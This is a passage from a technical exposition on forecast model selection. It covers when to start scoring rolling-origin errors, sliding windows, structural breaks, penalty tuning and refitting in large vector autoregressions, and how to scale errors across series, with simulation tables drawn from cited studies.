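and the same pieces appear in Ing's expansion of the total. An unneeded lag lowers RSS(T) by σ² times z_T², where z_T is its t-statistic on the full sample, and lowers RSS(S) by σ² times z_S², where z_S is its t-statistic on the first calibration window. The forecaster therefore adds the unneeded lag whenever

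z_T² > z_S² + log(T/S).

If S is a fixed share of T, log(T/S) is constant, so the chance of this event approaches a fixed value as T grows. That value can be computed from the joint distribution of the two t-statistics, which in long samples are standard normal with correlation √δ. The table shows this chance alongside the loss from the previous section, which is the percentage by which the excess error exceeds its minimum when coefficients decay algebraically with β = 2.

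| Selection method | Chance of adding one unneeded lag | Extra error when coefficients fade slowly |
|---|---|---|
| S/T = 0.8 | 30% | 0.1% |
| S/T = 0.5 | 21% | 1.2% |
| S/T = 1/3 | 16% | 2.9% |
| S/T = 0.1 | 8% | 11% |
| S/T = 0.01 | 2% | 33% |
| AIC | 16% | 0% |
| BIC at T = 1,000 | 1% | 46% |

A start at 80% has almost the same implied penalty as AIC but is nearly twice as likely to add the unneeded lag. AIC compares z_T² with the fixed number 2, whereas starting at 80% means comparing it with z_S² + 0.22, which is often close to zero. The implied penalty reflects the average loss from a coefficient and leaves out the noise in a comparison based on only a fifth of the data. The last column also leaves out this noise, so it understates the loss from a late start in samples of a few hundred observations.

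Ing's simulations show both effects. Ing generated 5,000 series for each setting from x(t+1) = φx(t) + ε(t+1) + θε(t) and chose the order by several methods. The table gives AIC's excess error divided by each method's for 1,000 observations, so values above one mean that the method forecast better than AIC.

| Process | S/T = 0.14 | S/T = 0.45 | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.9, θ = 0 (one true lag) | 2.33 | 1.27 | 4.07 |
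| φ = 0.5, θ = 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| φ = 0.5, θ = 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| φ = 0, θ = 0.98 (coefficients fade very slowly) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

BIC is the best method when the true model has one lag and the worst when the coefficients fade slowly. Starting the error count at 14% is a compromise. Its excess error was at most about 18% higher than AIC's across all sample sizes and processes, and less than half of AIC's when the true model had one lag. The differences in forecast accuracy are smaller than these ratios suggest. At 1,000 observations, estimating one coefficient adds only about 0.1% to the squared forecast error, so even a ratio of 4 is a small gain in accuracy.

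Some forecasters guard against unneeded complexity by adopting the larger model only if its forecasts are significantly better in a further test. Costantini and Kunst doubt that this helps, because a 5% test may favour the simpler model too strongly if the comparison of forecast errors already behaves like an information criterion. However, their simulations also show that simple models can forecast well in short samples. They compared a first-order autoregression with a model that adds a moving-average term, using series of 50 and 100 observations. The autoregression forecast better over a sizeable range of true parameter values, including many for which the moving-average term was not zero and the larger model was therefore the true one.

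### Sliding windows that grow more slowly than the sample

With a sliding window of length W, every scored fit uses W observations, so estimating each coefficient adds about σ²/W to the expected squared forecast error at every origin. By the same reasoning as before, the implied penalty is roughly 1 + T/W. The penalty is 3 for a window of half the sample and 11 for a window of 100 observations in a sample of 1,000, which is heavier than BIC's.

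Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, proved that when one candidate model contains the other, this method is consistent if W grows without limit but more slowly than T, and at least as fast as the square root of T. The first two conditions follow from the σ²/W that estimating a coefficient adds to the expected squared error of each forecast. Over the whole evaluation, an unneeded coefficient adds about σ²(T − W)/W, while the random part of the comparison has a standard deviation of about 2σ²√((T − W)/W). As W/T falls, the added error outgrows the noise, so the smaller model is chosen when it is correct. The window must still grow, because with a fixed W the added error per forecast never falls, and a predictor that reduces the error by less than σ²/W is left out however long the series is.

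Their simulations illustrate this with a series that depends on its own past and on a second variable x with coefficient γ. The larger model includes x and the smaller one omits it. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated samples, each with 1,000 observations, in which the forecaster picks the right model.

| Selection method | x irrelevant (γ = 0) | x useful (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| W = 10 | 100% | 1% |
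| W = 32 (√T) | 100% | 99% |
| W = 178 (T^¾) | 96% | 100% |
| W = 500 (half of T) | 82% | 100% |
| W = 800 (80% of T) | 70% | 98% |
| BIC on all the data | 99% | 100% |

In the second column, x lowers the squared error by about 0.08, since γ² is 0.0625 and the variance of x is 1.33. With W = 10, estimating its coefficient adds at least 0.1 to the error, so the smaller model forecasts better. More data make this clearer, so the share of right choices falls from 22% at T = 100 to under 1% at T = 1,000. When W is half of T, the forecaster wrongly includes x in 18% or 19% of samples at every sample size from 100 to 1,000, as one would expect from Inoue and Kilian's result. In a second experiment, with four unneeded coefficients, a window of 80% of the data led to the right model in only 34% to 37% of samples.

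When the coefficients are constant, BIC does slightly better than any of the windows, so there is little reason to use short ones. Inoue and colleagues caution that consistent model selection does not guarantee the best forecast. With constant coefficients, the forecast of observation T+1 should use all T observations, and they describe the slowly growing window as merely a device for obtaining consistency. Their proofs also require the larger model to be correctly specified, which an economic forecaster can rarely verify.

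### Choosing S in practice

A longer first window leaves fewer errors to compare, but those errors come from models fitted to more data and so closer to the final one. In simulations by Inoue and colleagues with 100 observations and γ = 0.25, the forecaster found the useful predictor in 55% of samples with a window of 20, 74% with a window of 50 and 69% with a window of 80. The short window made the estimate of the predictor's coefficient too erratic, and the long one left only about 20 errors to compare.

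*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) describes the same dilemma for short economic series. Long estimation samples leave too few observations to tell models apart, and short ones can give unstable fits. The paper replaces the rolling scheme with a form of k-fold cross-validation that predicts each year from all the others.

For a stable series of a few hundred observations, a reasonable default is to start counting errors between a third and halfway through the sample. The chance of adding one unneeded lag is then 16% to 21%, and the loss when coefficients fade slowly is at most 3%. Forecasters with good reason to expect a low order can start earlier, which gave large relative gains in Ing's simulations. The starting range applies to the data that remain after any final test period is set aside.

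An autoregression with K lags uses its first K observations as lags and needs at least K more to estimate its coefficients, so S must be at least 2K, or 2K + 1 with an intercept. The candidate with the most lags sets the limit for all of them, because a fair comparison scores every candidate at the same origins. For monthly data with 12 lags and an intercept, the limit is 25 observations.

Starting exactly at that limit is a bad idea because the approximation kσ²/t holds only when t is much larger than k. For normally distributed data with n independent rows, estimating the coefficients adds exactly kσ²/(n − k − 1) to the expected squared forecast error. With 12 coefficients and 15 rows this is 6σ², compared with 0.8σ² from the approximation and 0.06σ² at t = 200. One such origin can count as much against the larger model as a hundred later ones. Wei mentions difficulties with the accumulated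 error in finite samples and proposes another criterion, based on the Fisher information, that removes some of them. A simpler precaution is to start at several times the number of coefficients.

Seasonal data raise the limit further. A model with a separate level for each calendar month fits the first 12 months perfectly, so a single year cannot separate the seasonal pattern from noise. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), a guide to the forecasting program Prophet, starts with 730 days of retail data to cover at least two seasonal cycles. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) uses training windows of at least 730 observations for daily series (two years) and 157 for weekly series (three years). *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* switches off Prophet's yearly seasonality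 because each window holds only one year. All three settings are sensible, but they are based on the length of the season rather than a comparison of different starts.

### Structural breaks

All the penalties above assume that the process stays the same. A structural break, meaning a lasting change in the coefficients, is a further reason to start late, because errors from before the break measure how well each candidate forecast a process that no longer exists. In a monthly series of 240 observations with a break after month 120, setting S to 80 gives 160 errors to score, 40 of which come from the old process. Moving S to 120 removes those 40 errors but doesn't change which data the models are fitted to, a separate choice that the break also affects. With an expanding window, two-thirds of the training sample at origin 180 still comes from before the break.

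Inoue and Kilian found that when the forecaster does not model the break, both information criteria and simulated forecasts can select a model with strictly larger forecast errors than the best candidate. Short sliding windows can help. In the third experiment by Inoue and colleagues, γ, the coefficient on x, rises steadily from −0.5 at the start of the sample to 0.5 at the end. Its average is zero, so a regression on the whole sample finds almost no effect of x. BIC picked the larger model, which is the right one, in 5% of samples of 100 observations and 1% of samples of 1,000. With a sliding window of √T observations, the share rose from 19% to almost 100% as the sample grew.

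They then forecast US inflation with about 240 quarters of data, comparing an autoregression with models that add one economic variable. Their simulations favoured windows between √T and T^⅔, which here means 16 to 39 quarters. Models with unemployment or capacity utilisation forecast better than the autoregression for every window shorter than about 80 quarters and worse for longer ones. Short windows penalise extra coefficients more heavily, so the penalty alone would have produced the opposite pattern. A more likely explanation is that the relation between these variables and inflation changed. Tests for breaks gave p-values of 0.05 or lower for all 16 variables they tried.

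Choosing a window to find the true model is different from choosing one to forecast accurately. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, choose the window length that minimises the expected squared forecast error. This method performs well in their simulations under several types of structural change. According to *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023), the usual options are a rolling window or weights that fall exponentially with the age of an observation.

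These methods choose which data to use for fitting, and recent work applies the same idea to the errors. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) proposes a rolling window over the validation data, whose length adapts to how much the data appear to have changed. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, keeps all the errors and gives each validation block a weight. Setting S later is the special case in which the early blocks have weight zero and the others have equal weights.

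Baranovski proves an upper limit on the loss from choosing the wrong model. The limit is the sum of terms for drift, estimation and noise. Moving weight to recent blocks reduces the drift terms. The noise term is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it is smallest when the weights are equal and √K times as large when all the weight is on the last of K blocks. One over the sum of the squared weights is the number of equally weighted blocks that would give the same noise term. For a long monthly series with weights that halve every 24 months, that number is about 69.

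Two applications show that the best weights depend on the type of change. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. Equal weights were slow to reflect this, and using only the last block worked best with large samples and worst with small ones. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. With only the last block, the choice of predictor followed each temporary change, and equal weights were best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Weights that decayed at a rate fixed in advance were never the worst of the three weightings.

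This result gives only limited guidance for forecasting a single series. The proof assumes that all observations are independent, whereas an autoregression models the dependence between them. A single series also has one observation per period, and the noise term is largest when each period has few observations, which is a reason to spread the weight over many origins. Finding the weights that minimise Baranovski's limit is a convex problem, but it requires knowing how fast the process drifts, and a forecaster who knew that could choose S directly.

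## Refitting and a separate test period in large vector autoregressions

The first calibration window determines which errors count towards the choice of λ. With a large model, the forecaster must also decide how often to refit it and how much data to exclude from tuning. Wilms and Croux do not make clear whether they chose their penalties once or again in every window. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017) give a complete schedule in *VARX-L*.

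VARX-L is a family of penalised vector autoregressions for economic data. The X stands for exogenous series, which the model uses as predictors but does not forecast. In the main example, Nicholson and colleagues forecast 20 quarterly US series from four lags each of those series and 20 exogenous ones. Each equation has 160 slope coefficients, and the whole model has 3,200. The same λ applies to every coefficient, so the series are standardised before fitting.

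They try six penalties. The simplest, Basic, is the lasso. The others group coefficients so that a whole group can drop out of the model together. At each lag, the Own/Other penalty puts the effects of the forecast series on their own future values in one group and their effects on each other in another.

### Initialisation, tuning and evaluation

Nicholson and colleagues split the sample at T1 = T/3 and T2 = 2T/3, rounded down. The first third is the first calibration window. In the second third, they run rolling-origin cross-validation with an expanding window, scoring h-step-ahead forecasts from the T2 − T1 − h + 1 origins between T1 and T2 − h. They keep the λ with the lowest MSFE and hold it fixed through the last third, where they measure the accuracy they report. They still refit the coefficients there as each new quarter arrives.

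Tuning stops at origin T2 − h because a forecast from any later origin would have its target in the evaluation period. In one line, they start the evaluation at that same origin, which would count observation T2 in both periods. Starting one origin later avoids the overlap and matches the first evaluation date they give elsewhere, T2 + 1. The first window holds half of the data up to T2, a starting point at the late end of the range that order-selection theory supports for a stable series.

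The grid starts at the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero and moves down in equal steps on a log scale. By default it has 10 values and ends at 1/25 of the top one, so each value is about 70% of the one before. Nicholson and colleagues found this adequate in most scenarios, while grids with more values or a lower endpoint take more computation and often don't improve the forecasts. If tuning selects the lowest value on the grid, the best λ may lie below it, and the forecaster should extend the grid and tune again.

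### The cost of 650 fits

The US sample has T = 195 quarters, so T1 = 65 and T2 = 130. For one-step forecasts, the tuning origins run from 65 to 129, and fitting the model at 10 grid points for each of these 65 origins takes 650 fits. Four-step forecasts have 62 origins and need 620 fits. (The dates that Nicholson and colleagues report differ slightly from the formula, with 66 quarters for tuning and 60 for evaluation.) Each fit covers 20 equations, so one-step tuning requires 13,000 penalised regressions with 160 predictors each. The evaluation period needs only one fit per origin.

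The lasso has no explicit solution when there are many correlated predictors, so the program updates one coefficient at a time with the others fixed, and sweeps through the list until the values settle. The data at origin 66 are the data at origin 65 plus one new row, so the solution usually changes little. Nicholson and colleagues therefore start each fit from the solution at the previous origin, a "warm start", which takes far fewer sweeps than starting from zero. This does not make the solution worse, because the objective is convex and the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For the grouped penalties they also run most sweeps over only the groups that are currently nonzero, which saves the most time when λ is large.

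With warm starts, the forecaster has to fit the model at each origin in order, but can still run the ten values of λ on separate processors.

### Why the winner's tuning score is too low

As in the inner loop of Wilms and Croux, the winning λ's score is low partly because of luck. All the candidates face the same recessions, and the noise they share as a result does not affect the choice, so the bias comes only from noise specific to each λ. If ten candidates are equally accurate and their specific noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 2% of the MSFE, the lowest score will be about 3% too low on average. With 60 candidates, such as six penalties with ten values of λ each, it will be nearly 5% too low. Neighbouring values of λ produce similar forecasts, so the real bias is smaller, but it still grows with every setting tuned on the same errors.

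The eight-observation series from the worked example shows the effect on a small scale. If a forecaster tunes on origins 4 to 6 and keeps observation 8 for testing, the tuning scores are 1.574 for λ = 0 and 1.691 for λ = 24, so the forecaster selects λ = 0. Its squared error on observation 8 is 2.054, well above its tuning score, while the squared error for λ = 24 is 1.539. One test observation is too few to show which penalty is better, but in this example the tuning score for λ = 0 was a poor guide to its next error.

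The test period corrects the bias because its errors were not used to pick the winner, which is therefore no more likely to be lucky there than unlucky. The raw test score will not always exceed the tuning score, though, because one period may be harder to forecast than the other. US inflation and interest rates, for example, were unusually volatile in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which fall in the tuning period. Nicholson and colleagues account for this by dividing each model's MSFE by that of a naive forecast, the average of all past observations, over the same evaluation quarters.

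The correction works only as long as the forecaster makes no further choices with the test errors. Nicholson and colleagues suggest fitting several penalties and selecting the one with the best out-of-sample performance. If that means performance in the evaluation period, the selected penalty's score is again too low, because it is the lowest of several. Comparing the penalties by their tuning scores avoids this problem because the evaluation errors then play no part in the choice.

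### Results on macroeconomic data

The table gives the MSFE in the evaluation period relative to the naive forecast, so values below one are improvements. The larger model forecasts 40 series using 128 exogenous series and has 26,880 coefficients.

| Method | 20 series, 1 quarter ahead | 20 series, 4 quarters ahead | 40 series, 1 quarter ahead | 40 series, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
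| Own/Other | 0.777 | 0.958 | 0.759 | 0.968 |
| Basic (lasso) | 0.806 | 0.967 | 0.781 | 0.982 |
| Sparse Own/Other | 0.782 | 0.959 | 0.792 | 0.995 |
| Sparse Lag Group | 0.821 | 0.970 | 0.790 | 0.958 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.965 |
| Least squares, lags chosen by BIC | 0.946 | 1.160 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Least squares, lags chosen by AIC | 5.022 | 7.836 | 1.979 | 2.511 |

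The two "sparse" penalties can also set individual coefficients to zero within a group they keep. For 20 series, the Own/Other penalty lowers the squared error by 22% one quarter ahead but by only 4% a year ahead. AIC performs badly because one more lag of every series adds 40 coefficients to each equation, and AIC's small penalty per coefficient leads it to include far too many of them.

The Bayesian model shrinks its coefficients much as ridge does. Nicholson and colleagues tuned it by the same rolling procedure, so the gap between 0.777 and 0.941 comes from the type of penalty, not the tuning. Like Wilms and Croux, they did not measure how much the tuning contributes.

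In a smaller application, they forecast four Canadian series with 20 US series as exogenous predictors. The best penalty scored 0.827 one quarter ahead, compared with 0.879 for BIC. All these evaluation periods end in 2007, before the financial crisis, so they provide little evidence of how well a fixed λ works when the economy changes sharply.

### Choosing λ again after T2

A λ chosen on data from 1976 to 1992 may not suit 2007. One remedy is to move the tuning period forward with the origin and choose λ again from the same grid each quarter. Nicholson and Yan (2020), in *An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure*, compared this with a fixed λ for the lasso, applied to a single series with many exogenous predictors. On 100 simulated series with constant coefficients, re-selection lowered the MSFE by 0.8%. On three US series from 1997 to 2019, it raised the MSFE by 1% for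 the federal funds rate and by 7% for both consumer prices and output.

The tuning period for those series had only 37 quarters, so the scores were noisy. λ jumps when the lowest score moves from one grid point to another, and some of those jumps are caused by noise. Nicholson and Yan report that the re-selected λ rarely changed, but that the changes were large.

Their own method starts from the λ that ordinary rolling validation picks and adjusts it in small steps. Once the outcome for t+1 is known, they work out whether a slightly larger or smaller λ would have reduced the forecast error, and shift the logarithm of λ a little in that direction. They always make the forecast before the update, so the errors remain out of sample. With a fixed step size, the MSFE was 12%, 3% and 6% lower on the three series than with a fixed λ. A second version, which adapts the step to the curvature of the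 error, lowered it by 5%, 1% and 7%. However, all three series come from one country, they did not test whether the gains exceed chance, and the step size is one more setting to choose.

The method is also faster. When a new row arrives, Nicholson and Yan update the existing lasso solution instead of solving the problem again. They raise the weight on the new row from zero to one and track which coefficients enter or leave the model. This took about 360 milliseconds over 76 origins, compared with 1,307 for rolling validation with warm starts. It is faster partly because it follows one λ instead of a whole grid, but the forecaster still has to run one round of rolling validation to find the starting value. The method did noticeably worse without a good starting value.

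### Fixed training lengths and blocks

Han, Lu and Liu (2013) tune with a sliding window in *A Direct Estimation of High Dimensional Stationary Vector Autoregressions*. They fit each candidate pair of lag order and penalty on the n1 observations before each target, then average the errors over the last n2 targets. Every fit uses the same amount of data, so a few poorly estimated early fits cannot dominate the score.

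The drawback is that the chosen penalty suits a model fitted to n1 observations, which is half the series in their simulations, while the final estimate uses all of it. Their penalty applies to averages over the sample, and in their theory its best value is proportional to 1/√T, so a value tuned on half the data is about 1.4 times too large. In VARX-L, λ applies to sums, so the same rate implies that it should grow like √t. The best λ would rise by about 29% from the middle of the tuning period to the middle of the evaluation period. This is less than one step on the default grid, so sample growth alone is a weak reason to re-select λ.

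Han and colleagues also forecast the prices of 50 large US stocks, using a window of 100 days, 10 validation days and a single test day. Ridge had a lower tuning error than the lasso (14.20 against 15.28) but a higher test error (11.94 against 11.11). Their own estimator had the lowest error in both tuning (11.88) and testing (7.62). All three methods had lower errors on the test day than in tuning, the opposite of what selection bias would produce, which shows that a single test day provides little information.

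Another way to save time is to refit less often within the tuning period. Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues (2022) forecast US GDP growth in *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, using a recurrent neural network whose internal weights are random and fixed, so only a final ridge regression needs estimating. They keep the last 50 observations for validation and divide them into ten blocks of five. They fit on everything before the first block, score one-step forecasts over its five observations, add the block to the training data and refit. Each λ therefore needs 10 fits instead of 50, but the coefficients are up to four observations out of date. When they re-estimate the model over time, they repeat the whole selection.

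For 195 observations, ten values of λ and the VARX-L cut points, the designs need the following numbers of one-step fits.

| Design | Fits in tuning | Fits in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Refit at every origin, λ fixed after T2 | 650 | 65 |
| Refit at every origin, λ re-selected every quarter | 650 | 650 |
| Refit at every origin, λ updated in small steps after T2 | 650 | 65 (updates) |
| Refit every five quarters, λ fixed after T2 | 130 | 13 |
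| Fit once per period | 10 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the forecaster stores past errors; without that shortcut, re-selection would take 42,250 fits.

### How often refitting pays

The last row of the table resembles what Smeekes and Wijler did when they scored each λ on the last third of the sample without refitting. Whether that loses accuracy depends on how quickly the coefficients go out of date. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how refitting less often affects accuracy, using intervals from a week to a year. The study covered ten global models, meaning single models fitted to thousands of series at once. The data were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, daily Walmart sales from its successor M5, and weekly sales from the VN1 competition.

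Point forecast accuracy fell by less than 5% even with no refitting during the test year, and some neural networks forecast the M4 series slightly better when Zanotti refitted them less often. Prediction intervals were more sensitive, though the loss was typically under 2% when refits were still fairly frequent. With less frequent refitting, forecasts for the same date also changed less from one origin to the next, which matters to a business that plans around them. An earlier companion study, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, also found that less frequent refitting did not harm accuracy.

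Zanotti also tested two methods that fit each series separately, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA. Their accuracy got steadily worse as the interval between refits grew. A vector autoregression on 195 quarters is probably closer to these than to a global model, because a year without refitting withholds a noticeable share of its data. Frequent refitting is therefore the safer default for macroeconomic models, while rare refitting is a reasonable way to save computation for a model trained on thousands of series. Zanotti never re-tuned the hyperparameters, so the study is evidence about how often to refit the coefficients, not how often to re-select λ. For daily data, the most frequent refitting tested was weekly.

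Tuning should follow the same refitting schedule that the forecaster will use in practice. If the model will go a year between refits, scoring candidates just after refitting favours those that are accurate at first, which may not be those that stay accurate until the next refit.

### Matching the scored horizon to the use

One-step-ahead error is the wrong tuning criterion when the forecaster will use a forecast further ahead and fits a separate model for that horizon. Nicholson and colleagues fit separate models with a direct method, which regresses y(t+h) on the values known at t, so the coefficients and the best λ for h = 4 differ from those for h = 1.

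For example, in an autoregression of order one with φ = 0.9, the coefficient for horizon h is 0.9^h. If the series has variance one, the earlier formula for the best ridge penalty (error variance divided by the squared coefficient) gives these values.

| Horizon h | Coefficient | Share of variance the forecast explains | Best ridge λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 43% | 1.32 |
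| 12 | 0.28 | 8% | 11.5 |

The best penalty λ is more than five times as large at four steps as at one, and about 50 times as large at twelve. The formula ignores the correlation between errors from overlapping forecasts, and this correlation raises the best λ further. A λ tuned one step ahead would therefore shrink the longer-horizon models far too little.

In the VARX-L results for 20 series, the lasso kept about 290 of 3,200 coefficients for one-quarter forecasts and about 120 for four-quarter forecasts. The ranking of the penalties can also change with the horizon. For 40 series, Sparse Own/Other beat the naive forecast by 21% one quarter ahead but by less than 1% a year ahead, and Sparse Lag Group was the best method at that horizon.

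Longer horizons make the tuning scores noisier. Four-quarter forecasts from neighbouring origins share three quarters of shocks, so 62 of them contain little more information than 15 non-overlapping ones. One-step scoring is still sensible when the forecaster iterates a single one-step model, feeding each forecast back in as data, provided the model is close to correct. Ballarin and colleagues choose their ridge penalty this way and then iterate up to four quarters ahead. If the model is a poor approximation, its errors compound with each iteration, and one-step scores do not measure this. Nicholson and colleagues cite evidence that direct forecasts are more robust to this kind of error. They could not iterate anyway, because they do not forecast the exogenous series.

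Many decisions depend on forecasts over a range of horizons. A retailer ordering stock for the next 13 weeks needs reasonably accurate forecasts for each week, so the natural score for each λ is the average squared error over all 13 weeks. Zanotti uses this span for the weekly sales data.

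## Putting errors from series of different sizes on one scale

A forecaster who uses one λ for several series, as Wilms and Croux do, has to average errors measured in different units. Suppose series A has a standard deviation of 200, series B has one of 2, and the forecaster compares two values of λ. Each value gives one forecast error per series, but the arithmetic would be the same with root mean squared errors over many origins.

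| | Error on A | Error on B | Raw MSFE | Standardised MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 100 | 2 | (10,000 + 4)/2 = 5,002 | (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 |
| Candidate 2 | 104 | 1 | (10,816 + 1)/2 = 5,408.5 | (0.270 + 0.25)/2 = 0.260 |

Candidate 1 has the lower raw MSFE because it is slightly more accurate on series A. Candidate 2 halves the error on series B, but that lowers the raw MSFE by only 1.5. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of its series gives Candidate 2 the lower MSFE.

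### Scaling as a choice of weights

Every score of this kind is a weighted average,

score(λ) = 1/q · Σᵢ wᵢ · MSEᵢ(λ),

where MSEᵢ(λ) is the mean squared error on series i and q is the number of series. Raw MSFE sets every weight to 1, and standardised MSFE sets wᵢ = 1/σᵢ². In the example, standardising gives B 10,000 times the weight of A. Candidate 1's advantage on A is 816 squared units and candidate 2's advantage on B is 3, so candidate 2 wins whenever B's weight is more than 272 times A's. That happens when A's standard deviation is more than 16.5 times B's.

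The same reversal occurs in real data. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2023), in *Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"*, compared several methods on the 72 monthly series of the CIF 2016 forecasting competition. The first method averages the forecasts of models fitted to similar series. The last, a pooled autoregression, uses one intercept and one set of coefficients for all the series. The last column gives the scaled error, which is the method's error divided by the error of a naive forecast.

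| Method | Root mean squared error, mean over series | Root mean squared error, median series | Scaled error, mean over series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over similar series | 632,469 | 117 | 1.12 |
| Exponential smoothing | 722,426 | 108 | 1.11 |
| ARIMA | 641,598 | 127 | 1.19 |
| Pooled autoregression | 1,456,161 | 249,604 | 105,107 |

A few very large series determine the first column, where averaging is best and exponential smoothing is third. After scaling, exponential smoothing is slightly ahead, but the gaps among the top three are small, and Neubauer and Filzmoser found no significant differences between the methods on any measure. The effect of the large series is clearer for the pooled model. Its raw error is only 2.3 times the best one, but it is useless on most of the series, presumably because the largest series set its common intercept.

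Raw errors are still the right choice when all the series share a unit and the forecaster cares about the total, such as the cost of over-ordering across a warehouse. A forecaster can also scale the errors and then weight each series by its importance. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) describes a retail sales contest that weighted each series' scaled error by the series' share of dollar sales, so a product's influence depended on its revenue rather than the number of units sold.

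Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the score easy to interpret. A series' out-of-sample R² is one minus the ratio of its squared forecast errors to its squared deviations from its mean. Each series' standardised score is therefore close to 1 − R², and equal to it if σᵢ comes from the scored period. A forecast that is only as accurate as the series' mean has a score of about 1. In the example, candidate 1 has an R² of 0.75 on A and zero on B, while candidate 2 has 0.73 and 0.75.

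Agarwal, Alomar and Shah (2020), in *On Multivariate Singular Spectrum Analysis*, rescale every series to mean zero and variance one before computing root mean squared errors, because this "weighs the error on each time series equally". On the M5 sales data, all seven forecasting methods they compared had average errors between 1.02 and 1.12. These averages include runs with observations removed or noise added, but they suggest that none of the methods did better than forecasting each product's mean, which raw errors in units sold would not have shown.

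### Other ways to scale

The main alternatives differ in what they divide the squared error by.

| Scaling | Divide the squared error by | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Large series dominate |
| Standard deviation | mean of (y(t) − ȳ)² | Trends inflate it |
| Naive error | mean of (y(t) − y(t−1))² | It vanishes on a flat history |
| Observed value | y(t+1)² | The ratio explodes near zero |
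| Residual variance | mean squared residual of a fitted model | It depends on the model |

A series that rises by 1 unit a month for 240 months, with independent noise of standard deviation 2, has a variance of about 4,804, of which the trend contributes 240²/12 = 4,800. Even a perfect model of the trend has a mean squared error of about 4, which gives a score of 4/4,804 = 0.0008 after dividing by the variance. Doubling the errors would add only 0.0025 to that score, whereas a 1% rise in squared error on a series of pure noise adds 0.01. The trending series therefore has almost no influence on the choice of λ.

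A series that drifts without a fixed trend has the same problem. Over n months, the sample variance of a random walk is on average about n/6 times the variance of its steps, or about 40 times over 240 months. Wilms and Croux largely avoid this because their response variable is a part of the monthly change, not the level.

The naive error, which comes from using the current value as the forecast of the next one, is much less sensitive to trends. In the example above, the mean squared change is 1 + 8 = 9, so the perfect model scores 4/9 = 0.44. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed this scaling for absolute errors and called the result the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

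MASE = mean of |e| / [ 1/(n−1) · Σₜ |y(t) − y(t−1)| ],

where the sum runs from t = 2 to n over the observations used for fitting. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors are on average twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors on the fitting data. For seasonal data, y(t−m) replaces y(t−1), with m = 12 for monthly series. Forecasters who tune on squared errors can use the version in the table, whose square root is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) used in the M5 contest.

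MASE is undefined only if every value in the history is the same. Hyndman and Koehler compared it with the standard measures on Disney's monthly stock returns, the sales of a lubricant, and a series from the M3 forecasting competition. The first two contain zeros and the third has runs of equal values. Of the measures compared, only MASE worked on all three. Measures that divide each error by the naive error for the same date failed because a single unchanged month makes the divisor zero. Even without exact zeros, such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance. MASE divides all of a series' errors by one number. Franses shows in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) that it therefore fits the standard tests of equal forecast accuracy, while various other criteria do not.

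An almost flat history still inflates the scaled error. If a product sold one unit in the middle of a 24-month window and nothing in the other months, its mean squared change is 2/23, and a later error of one unit scores 11.5. This one product can count as much as ten ordinary series. Dividing by the variance makes the problem worse, raising the score for the same error to 25. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) uses inclusion rules to leave out series with a zero divisor. A tuning procedure needs a similar rule or a minimum divisor, which the forecaster should set before looking at the scores.

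Dividing by the observed value turns the error into a proportion. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* uses this rule to tune models of Ontario's weekly COVID-19 cases, minimising

MSRE = 1/N · Σ ( (y − ŷ)/y )².

There is only one series, so dividing each error by that week's actual count changes the relative weight of weeks, not of series. This keeps the largest waves from dominating the score, but an error of 50 cases in a week with 100 then counts as much as an error of 5,000 in a week with 10,000. With an actual count of 2 and a forecast of 20, the squared relative error is 81, enough to outweigh hundreds of ordinary weeks. A count of zero makes the score undefined. The study acknowledges that percentage errors are unstable near zero and describes plans to report absolute and scaled errors as well.

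This rule also favours forecasts that are too low. A forecast of zero has a relative error of exactly 1, while a forecast that is too high can have a relative error of any size. The forecast with the lowest expected MSRE is E[1/y]/E[1/y²], where E denotes the expected value. If next week's count is equally likely to be 50 or 150, that forecast is 60, although the mean is 100. When a larger λ pulls forecasts of positive counts towards zero, choosing λ by MSRE will tend to give too large a value.

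For its charts, the Ontario study rescales the mean absolute percentage errors within each period so that the best configuration scores 0 and the worst scores 1, then averages across periods. A period's weight in the average therefore depends on which models the study included. Errors of 10%, 12% and 20% become 0, 0.2 and 1. Adding a model with an error of 110% would change the first three scores to 0, 0.02 and 0.1, and the differences between them would almost disappear from the average.

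The last option is the residual variance, the variance of the errors left after fitting a model. Wilms and Croux use a version of it to estimate the coefficients, with a likelihood that weights the errors by the inverse of their covariance matrix. They tune λ with a score that uses standard deviations instead, so they choose the coefficients and λ with different weights.

For a stationary first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the three scalings give the best possible one-step forecast these scores.

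| φ | Divided by the variance: 1 − φ² | Divided by the mean squared change: (1 + φ)/2 | Divided by the residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
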